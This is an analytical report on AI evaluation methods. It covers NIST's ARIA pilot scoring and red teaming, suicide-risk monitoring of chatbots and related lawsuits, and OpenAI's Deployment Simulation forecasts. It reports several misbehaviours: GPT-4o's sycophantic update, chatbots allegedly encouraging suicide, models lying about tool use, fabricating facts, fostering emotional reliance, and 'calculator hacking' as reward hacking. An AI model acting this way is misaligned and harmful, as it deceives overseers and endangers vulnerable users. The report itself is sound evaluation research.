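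The spoiler scenario is a doubtful substitute for dangerous information. An early plan for the pilot, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), gave dangerous biological materials as an example of what the spoilers stood for. Developers train chatbots to refuse questions about weapons and often add separate filters, but few do this for television plots. A chatbot could therefore reveal spoilers and still refuse to help with a pathogen. The users' motives also differ. Field testers wanted to avoid spoilers, while a person looking for dangerous information wants to find it. Only the red team had a similar aim, since it tried to extract spoilers.

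Meal planning is a worse proxy for bias. Suggesting a recipe with nuts to someone with a nut allergy is an error that could cause serious harm, but bias is a disparity between groups. To find it, NIST would have to compare error rates between groups, such as people who keep halal and people who are vegetarian. The early plan aimed to explore differences between groups. It listed worse performance in languages other than English as part of the risk, but specified that all scenarios would be in English.

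Travel planning is the soundest stand-in of the three, because inventing a ferry is the same kind of error as inventing a drug dose. The error rates may still differ, since a chatbot may have much more information about Baltimore than about medicine.

NIST could check whether spoilers are a good stand-in for private information by giving the same applications invented customer records to protect, then seeing whether those that leaked the most spoilers also leaked the most records. However, seven applications would be too few to show a convincing pattern.

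*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), by another group at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, starts from real uses instead. The group asked experts in financial services to fill in a worksheet naming a system's direct and indirect users, its expected good and bad effects, and the metrics. The experts described six uses, such as drafting credit memos and reports of suspicious activity. A language model expanded these into 107 scenarios, and people reviewed its work at each of three stages. A bank could see at once why such a scenario matters, but a hospital could not reuse it as easily as a test about television. The group has not yet tested any applications on these scenarios.

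### Fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users

Every application went through three levels of testing. In the first, called model testing, an engineer ran a script of fixed prompts. NIST lists three prompts for the spoiler scenario, five for travel and eight for meals. In one, the engineer asked how a travel plan would change if a friend used a wheelchair, and in another, the engineer asked for hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. These are enough prompts to confirm that an application works, but too few to show that errors are rare. Even if three independent prompts produced no spoilers, the true spoiler rate could be as high as 63%.

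At the second level, red teamers tried to make the applications break their guardrails. At the third level, field testers used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip of their own choosing, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. Both groups then filled in questionnaires.

Red teaming is a common way to look for harms, but *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to judge the results. Companies often use their own staff. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-house teams miss harms because they lack diversity and favour the developer's categories over those that users might suggest. The ARIA exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues include some of its organisers, so they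 could be expected to favour public red teaming, but their argument for recruiting widely is reasonable.

Recruiting widely changes who attacks a system, but the instructions still influence what those people look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 works on red teaming and ran simulations that varied the instructions but kept the attacking model the same. Features of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

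ARIA's instructions told red teamers which guardrails to break and gave examples, such as getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. A person following them would probably find little besides false travel advice. The questionnaire asked red teamers whether any harmful results fell outside the scenario, but the answers did not count towards the score. The share of successful attacks also can't show how often ordinary users would encounter a problem, because it is calculated only from attacks.

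### Working out one score

Trained annotators read the dialogues without being told which level they came from, though an attack is often easy to recognise. They judged, among other things, whether the application had broken a guardrail and whether its information was useful and up to date. NIST converted the annotators' answers and the questionnaire responses to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

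It combined these numbers in a "measurement tree", in which each branch summarises the branches below it. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), most branches take the mean of the numbers below them, but the branch for field testers' opinions takes the median. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

For the travel application, the calculation is:

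*fixed prompts = (0 + 0 + 3.00 + 0 + 0.62) ÷ 5 = 0.72*

*red teaming = (annotators 3.52 + red teamers 2.24) ÷ 2 = 2.88*

*field test = (annotators 3.06 + field testers 1.67) ÷ 2 = 2.36*

*overall = the highest of 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36 = 2.88*

NIST's published figures for all three applications follow these rules, apart from small differences due to rounding:

| | Travel planner | Spoiler application | Meal planner |
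|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed prompts** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| **Field test** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. Using the mean instead would have given the travel application a score of 1.99. But the highest of three uncertain scores is often too high by chance, especially when it is based on only a few prompts.

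Averaging does hide bad results lower in the tree. Annotators judged the travel application's red-team dialogues on eight items, one of which was guardrail violations. Their judgements make up half the red-team score, so violations count for one sixteenth of it. Raising the violations score from 3.87 to the maximum of 10, with nothing else changed, would have raised the red-team score only from 2.88 to 3.26. An evaluator who cares about leaks should look at the violations score separately, which the tree at least makes possible.

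### Where the levels disagree

The meal planner looked much riskier on fixed prompts (6.30) than in the field test (2.80). Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may have handled single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

The first explanation is not enough, because the gap is almost as large without the users' opinions. Annotators answered five questions at both levels, and their scores for the meal planner on those five averaged 6.30 for the fixed prompts and 2.84 for the field test.

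The prompts are a more likely cause. One of the eight was a complaint that a recipe had no cheese, which makes sense only as a follow-up to an earlier answer. If the script sent it on its own, a poor reply would reveal little about the application. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that the meal planner's high scores come from small samples.

The spoiler application's score moved the other way, rising from 2.29 on fixed prompts to 4.29 in the field test. It rose even though the typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any spoilers, which gave that question a score of 0. The testers' ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction each scored 5.00, the middle of the scale. NIST took the median of the five questions, so the testers' branch also scored 5.00 and the good result on spoilers did not affect it.

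Using a mean would have lowered the field-test score from 4.29 to 3.46 and the overall score to 3.55, and made red teaming the riskiest level. The application's overall risk score therefore depends on which of two kinds of average is used, and comes partly from testers who found the application mediocre.

Annotators did record some guardrail violations in the same field test, with a score of 3.26. They may have noticed spoilers that the testers missed. But they also counted cases where the application withheld permitted information, so the annotators' and testers' results don't necessarily conflict.

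### Why nobody should rank the applications

The meal planner scored 6.30 and the travel planner 2.88, but the meal planner is not necessarily riskier. The three applications used different models for different tasks and faced different prompts, so nobody can tell whether a bad score came from the model or from a hard task. NIST states that comparisons between them are not meaningful, and Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. A fair comparison would need several applications to attempt the same scenario, and uncertainty ranges for their scores.

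Some items did not distinguish between the applications. In red teaming, all three scored 4.69 for superfluous information, and in the field test they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Scores this close for three different chatbots are more likely to come from the scoring than from how the chatbots behaved.

Another problem is that the tree may average scores from different sets of dialogues. Under the design document's procedure, annotators judge usefulness in every dialogue but superfluous information only in dialogues with a guardrail violation. The pilot's counts are broadly consistent with this, with 391 annotations for usefulness and 65 for superfluous information. If the pilot restricted the category in this way, its score for superfluous information describes only dialogues with a violation, while the other items in the average also cover dialogues without one.

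### When annotators disagree

Four annotators gave 964 answers on whether a dialogue contained a guardrail violation, in a pilot with 508 annotated dialogues. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The other 223 answers had no determination because of the reply to an earlier question. "Yes" makes up 29% of the "yes" and "no" answers, or 25% if "unable to determine" is included. NIST also lists 267 "calibrated" answers, apparently those the annotators had reviewed together, of which 18% were "yes". These may cover different dialogues, so the lower share may not be due to the annotators' discussion.

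Annotators were supposed to resolve disagreements by consensus. Where they could not, the design document required NIST to keep the separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. This is sensible in research because a disagreement can show that a definition is unclear. For example, two careful readers might differ over whether naming a character's future husband spoils a plot. But once the answers enter the tree, a middling score could mean either that annotators agreed about violations in some dialogues or that they disagreed about many. NIST should publish the rate of agreement next to each score.

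### Choosing the items afterwards

According to the design document, the pilot would produce scores on four dimensions, including safety and the management of harmful bias. The published trees cover only one, "validity and reliability". The meal planner scenario was meant to represent bias, but its score doesn't measure bias.

NIST matched the annotation and questionnaire items to this construct only after testing had finished. Nothing suggests that it chose items to favor anyone, but fixing the measure in advance would have given readers more protection against that. Choosing items late also limits what the score can cover, because nobody can go back and ask testers a missing question.

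Greenberg and colleagues cite a definition of reliability as performing without failure over a given time. A test of this might give an application the same request on several days, but the items in the score describe single dialogues. The field testers were asked whether they could rely on the application, but the score omits their answers and includes how satisfying they found the information. The omission may be justified, since people can trust an unreliable chatbot. If NIST had chosen what to include in the score before testing, it could have added a question or a repeated task that measured reliability directly.

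NIST says future evaluations can match items to constructs at the design stage. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### Testers who have nothing to lose

The published trees include opinions from 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers. A problem that none of the 19 encountered could still affect about 15% of users. Nineteen people are also too few to compare groups, which was a goal of the early plan.

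Recruiting more testers would not make them users of a deployed system. NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Field Testers* describes the setting as "simulated real-world conditions". A tester who gets a false train time won't miss a train, so has less reason to check the time. A real traveller might check more carefully, or might be in a hurry and not check at all. The questionnaire asked how likely testers were to cook the meal or take the trip, which measures intention rather than harm. Schwartz and colleagues call any guardrail violation a "materialized risk", although a recipe that violates a guardrail is only a system error if nobody cooks it.

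### FRAME's proposal

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a larger successor to this kind of test. Reva Schwartz was also the first author of ARIA's design document. The pair's Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would recruit standing panels so that thousands of people could try commercial systems remotely. Participants would report when they corrected an answer, worked around it or gave up. Repeated studies could look for effects that build up, such as growing reliance on a chatbot.

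FRAME would also run scripted chatbot sessions on the same scenarios. People and a language model would score both sets of results by the same rules. For an application like ARIA's meal planner, this could show whether scripted prompts, human behaviour or the scoring caused a gap between the testing levels.

A "metrics hub" would publish six families of measures: how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, signs of harm, value to organisations, and wider effects on society. Schwartz and Waters have not yet published exact formulas for the measures. Organisations would pay for trials and could suggest questions, but the university's policies would govern the methods and what gets published.

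The proposal keeps ARIA's stand-in scenarios, partly to protect participants. Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that stand-ins can become "misleading shortcuts" if nobody validates them, so FRAME will need to validate the scenarios before its panels can provide good evidence about grave risks. The panels would suit other questions better. For example, Schwartz and Waters mention that a sponsor might test a benefits chatbot, and a panel could show how many people check a deadline it gives them against the benefits office's letter.

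## Chatbot users at risk of suicide

NIST's field testers faced little risk from a chatbot's bad advice, but some users of commercial chatbots are considering suicide, and a bad reply could seriously harm them. OpenAI already tested its models' answers to questions about suicide before releasing them. But until October 2025, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, the company had not published estimates of how many showed signs of suicidal planning.

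### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model agree with users too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

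Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests, asked expert staff to chat with the model and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model. Some experts thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

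User approval was a poor measure of sycophancy because people often like being agreed with, which made the trial results look better. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect the same preference, and it thinks this probably made the sycophancy worse.

The existing tests on suicide could easily have missed the danger too. A chatbot might give a helpline number to anyone who mentions suicide, yet spend weeks agreeing with a lonely user that nobody cares about them. OpenAI said it had seen fewer people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

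### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters, had allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability, according to The Nation (2026).

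The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its reply, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

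That count is hard to interpret without the total number of replies that mattered. A hundred good replies could be nearly all of that total or a small share of it, and a single reply that encouraged him toward suicide could outweigh the rest.

Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI faced seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought the Raine case and others into a single proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose deaths were the subject of early cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026. One of them concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old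 in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death after Mathias said he was suicidal.

The deaths are real, but nobody has established in court that a chatbot caused them. The cases are at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026. The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to a service.

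Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida filed one in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. That accusation probably depends less on proving what caused any particular death.

### The monitoring question

Lawsuits can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many similar cases never reach a court. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend starting with a "monitoring question" that has four parts. Their question about suicide is:

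| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| **Subject** | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
| **Opportunity** | The user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| **Risk event** | The system encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| **Timeframe** | One calendar year |

The rate is the number of risk events divided by the number of opportunities. An evaluator could instead count the teenagers who died by suicide after such a conversation. That would measure the harm more directly, but few recorded incidents would match, and it would leave out people who survived an attempt.

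Public incident records are nearly useless for answering the question in the table. Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, after removing duplicates and general reports. Entries in the AI Incident Database added up to between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations for 2025. Almost all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

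### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. One figure can't be used to check the other, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of messages, and the second also includes less direct signs.

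OpenAI defined the signs with help from mental health experts and used a detection system to look for them in real conversations. It did not publish the system's error rates, the number of conversations it examined or a margin of error. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that small changes in method could alter the figures considerably.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share was still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people a week had such conversations. Estimating a yearly total requires knowing how many of them return. It would be about 1.35 million if the same people appeared every week, and about 70 million if they were different people each week.

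OpenAI gave no new estimate of this share in that update or in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May. The newer figures come from internal tests of difficult cases, in which safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the signs of risk were spread over several conversations. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. Anthropic has also published test results for how its model Claude handles these conversations. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable estimate of how many Gemini users were at risk, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

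### From distress to bad replies

The 0.15% describes users, and most of them may have received a good reply. Three rates are easy to confuse:

| Rate | Denominator | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| **Users in distress** | All users active in a week | About 0.15% |
| **Bad replies** | Replies to users in distress | Percentage reductions, and scores on difficult tests |
| **People harmed** | Users in distress | No estimate |

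OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safeguards and a new version of its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. It did not give the starting rate, so the fall could have been, for example, from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The new version behaved as intended 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 77% for the previous one. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The correct reply is also not always obvious, and even clinicians who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

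Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless used error rates from these tests to answer their monitoring question. They estimated that American users had 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated 12 million relevant conversations, with bad responses in 4 million. The share of conversations with bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number rose by two thirds.

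These totals are probably much too high. If chatbots failed in ordinary conversations a tenth as often as in the difficult tests, the number for 2025 would be 400,000. The estimate also applies OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot and to both years.

The fall from 60% to 33% may exaggerate the progress. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a constant error would cancel out when they compare the two years, but the error may not be constant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around cases that existing models handled poorly, and a new model is likely to improve more on those cases than on typical ones. The framework classifies the trend as "mitigating", meaning more exposure but less harm per exposure, with a probability of only 58.6%.

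### From a bad reply to an injury

A bad reply is a system error, but it may not harm the user, who may ignore it or get help from a friend. Someone may also die after receiving only good replies. To find out how many people chatbots harm, researchers would need to know what happened to users afterwards and what would have happened without the chatbot.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 900 million users, that would be 90,000 deaths a year. Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died, even if it had no effect on them. But if the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 900 extra deaths a year, and nobody would notice them in the total. It could also lower the rate by 1% by persuading people to seek help, and the 900 lives saved each year would be just as hard to detect.

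The detailed personal history presented in a lawsuit can provide evidence about what caused one death, but it can't show the net effect of chatbots on all users. A long-term study that compared similar people with and without access to a chatbot could better estimate that effect, but it would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths. Researchers could more easily measure suicidal thoughts or whether people sought treatment.

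### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Even the first rate, users in distress, depends on software that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe such a detector. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.15% of conversations show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million conversations, it would produce:

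| | Signs of planning | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| **Not flagged** | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| **Total** | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 1.13% of conversations, more than seven times the true share, and only about 12% of its flags are right. If *p* is the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share it flags is:

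*f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)*

Solving for *p* gives the corrected estimate:

*p = (f − (1 − c)) ÷ (s + c − 1)*

Here that is (0.011335 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, as it should be.

The correction works only if the evaluator knows the specificity very precisely. The same flags would imply a true share of 0.04% if the specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 conversations that show no signs of planning. Errors in sensitivity matter much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 0.17%.

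An easier method is to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. The share of flags that are right is called the precision, and the corrected estimate is:

*p = f × precision ÷ sensitivity*

If clinicians read 1,000 flagged conversations and confirmed 119, the estimate would again be 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.18%, assuming the detector's sensitivity is known. Sensitivity is hard to measure because only about one in 6,600 unflagged conversations is a missed case. Clinicians could find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that the detector almost flagged.

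Overall agreement between people and software is not enough to validate labels for such rare events. In a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic considered its labels satisfactory when people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. That may be adequate for common types of conversation, but with suicidal planning at 0.15%, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.85% of the time.

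False positives are a bigger problem when counting users than when counting conversations. If the example detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 18% of harmless users who had 20 conversations in a week (1 − 0.99^20). OpenAI acknowledges that a useful detector for rare cases must produce some false positives, but it does not say whether it corrected the 0.15% figure for them. If that figure is a raw count of flagged users, OpenAI's detector must be far more specific than the one in this example. It could still have missed many people who never stated their intentions explicitly.

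### Measuring the chatbot's behaviour

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, examines only the chatbot's replies and doesn't judge the user's state of mind. It covers eight chatbot behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a substitute for people, promises unconditional agreement or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

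The team settled the definitions before building any detectors. It then used AI models to generate 47,062 replies and to label almost all of them for every behaviour. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4%. In the best detector, a simple statistical model picked out suspicious replies and a language model judged only those. On human-labelled replies, its precision averaged 0.86 and its recall 0.76, so about one flag in seven was wrong and it missed about a quarter of the real cases.

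Those figures come from a test set in which the behaviours were unusually common. In ordinary conversations, a larger share of flags would probably be wrong, for the same reason as in the suicide example. On excerpts from conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, estimated precision fell to 76%.

The study also ran the detector on two collections of real conversations. It flagged 14.9% of replies in DelusionEval, which contains conversations linked to delusions, and 1.5% in a sample from WildChat, a broad collection of chatbot use. The WildChat figure is puzzling because the language model flagged only 0.4% when it judged every reply. The two-stage detector flags only replies that the language model confirms, so it should not have flagged more. Neither figure is an estimate of how common the behaviours are.

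In DelusionEval, a reply that came right after one flagged for a given behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to be flagged for it too. This could mean that one such reply leads to more, or only that a few conversations contain most of them. Either way, a monitor could look for repeated flags, which helps with harms that build up slowly.

The eight behaviours do not include a bad reply to a suicidal user, and the study did not check whether the flags predict any injury. Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link the flags to injuries. Until someone does this, a company could reduce the flags without knowing whether it had helped anyone.

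### Adolescents

Several of the best-known cases involve teenagers, but OpenAI has not published its 0.15% estimate by age. If a tenth of users were teenagers and they showed signs of suicidal planning three times as often as adults, an overall rate of 0.15% would mean a rate of 0.375% for teenagers and 0.125% for adults.

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. Teenagers are more sensitive to rewards than adults and less able to stop, so the same reply may affect them differently. The paper proposes measuring how long adolescents take to end a conversation, how much of their social contact is with AI, and how reliably a chatbot directs them to help when they are in distress. It reports no results for these measures.

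The evidence on how many teenagers use chatbots for support is better. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, which includes emotional support. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they handled explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm better than before, but judged them unsafe for the wider range of mental health conditions that affect young people.

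A company would need to know its users' ages to report a separate rate for teenagers. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI does not take adequate steps to find out whether users are children. If the company estimated ages with software, every adult wrongly classed as a teenager would pull the rates for teenagers and adults closer together. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and notifies parents about safety concerns. The number of notifications would not measure distress among teenagers in general, since it covers only families that use the controls.

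### What outsiders can check

Anyone can send a chatbot invented messages and score the replies. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a study that asked each of three chatbots the same 30 questions 100 times. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. None of the chatbots directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered questions at the lowest level. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the middle levels, where a person's intentions are harder to read.

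Repeating the questions showed how consistent the chatbots were, but 30 questions are a small sample of what people in distress might write. Single questions also can't show how chatbots behave in long conversations, where OpenAI admits its safeguards can become less reliable. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also said its software had sometimes failed to block content because it underestimated how severe the content was.

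Outside tests can still show change over time if researchers keep the questions the same. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported in August that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. OpenAI called the result "encouraging progress".

Surveys can reach people whose conversations researchers never see. AJMC describes a November 2025 survey that asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they sought mental health advice from chatbots, whether it helped and whether they had told anyone. Respondents can say how they felt about the advice but may not recognise a bad reply, and the survey can't include anyone who has died.

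Outsiders need company data to check how often real users in distress receive bad replies, or to recalculate OpenAI's 0.15%. Courts and regulators can demand some of this data. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in 2025 and asked several companies about their safety practices for children and teenagers, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Companies can also replay stored conversations to test new models before release.

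Independent researchers could learn a good deal without reading anyone's messages by sending OpenAI a detector and asking only for totals, such as the number of flags by age group. The journalists took this approach with Amsterdam's welfare records. Clinicians bound by confidentiality would still have to read a sample of conversations to measure the detector's errors, and the researchers would have to trust OpenAI to run the code on all the relevant data. But OpenAI could publish the error rates of its own detector now, without giving outsiders access to any conversations.

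## Predicting misbehaviour rates from real conversations

OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it will reply badly in ordinary use. In June 2026 the company published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting that rate before a release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and a longer paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the details.

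### Replaying old conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The method works like this:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, after removing identifying information. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
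4. A grading model checks each reply against a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of replies showing a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 categories on the list, 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

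The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, so the rates may not hold for those chats.

### Will the rate rise or fall?

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These were the cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual tests of difficult conversations got seven right (54%). Across all 20 categories, including dishonesty, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

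Thirteen cases are not many, and the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to nearly 100%. Nine of the 13 came from earlier releases, which the team analysed afterwards. The comparison is also a little unfair to the usual tests. Three of their six misses were about extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the tests, so they predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the tests seven times.

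If smaller changes in harmful content are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16. OpenAI focuses on large changes because they matter most to a release decision. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

### How close were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5, meaning half of the forecasts were off by more than that. If a forecast of 2 bad replies in 10,000 is off by a factor of 1.5, the real rate is either about 1.3 or 3 in 10,000. Over ten million replies, that is either about 1,300 or 3,000 bad replies.

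The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Hate** | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| **Unsafe help with self-harm** | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| **Encouraging emotional reliance** | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **"Calculator hacking"** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

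The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The forecast for emotional reliance would have given false reassurance, because it was slightly below the old model's rate, while the real rate rose to two and a half times that level.

Going by the published rates, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error factor as the simulation, 1.5, and a smaller worst error, about 5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66).

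The simulation came closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the categories were picked for having changed. The simulation is more useful for warning of big changes than for improving on last year's numbers in general, and it missed the change in emotional reliance.

The simulation predicted real rates better than the usual tests, whose scores are hard to turn into rates. To convert them, the team fitted a line for each category relating test scores to real rates for three earlier models, then used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had no failures in the test on non-violent crime, so the line gave an estimate of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

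OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results come from the second set, so those forecasts were blind but made after the release. The first set did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the usual tests (p = 0.13). The evidence that the method works before a release, when a company needs it, is therefore weaker than the headline figures suggest. Williams and colleagues disclose this, along with two later corrections that both weakened their case.

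The forecast and outcome can also agree when both are wrong. The same grading model produced both numbers, so if it misses half of all hateful replies before and after release, the two rates will still match.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Nobody had listed this behaviour beforehand. OpenAI calls it "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

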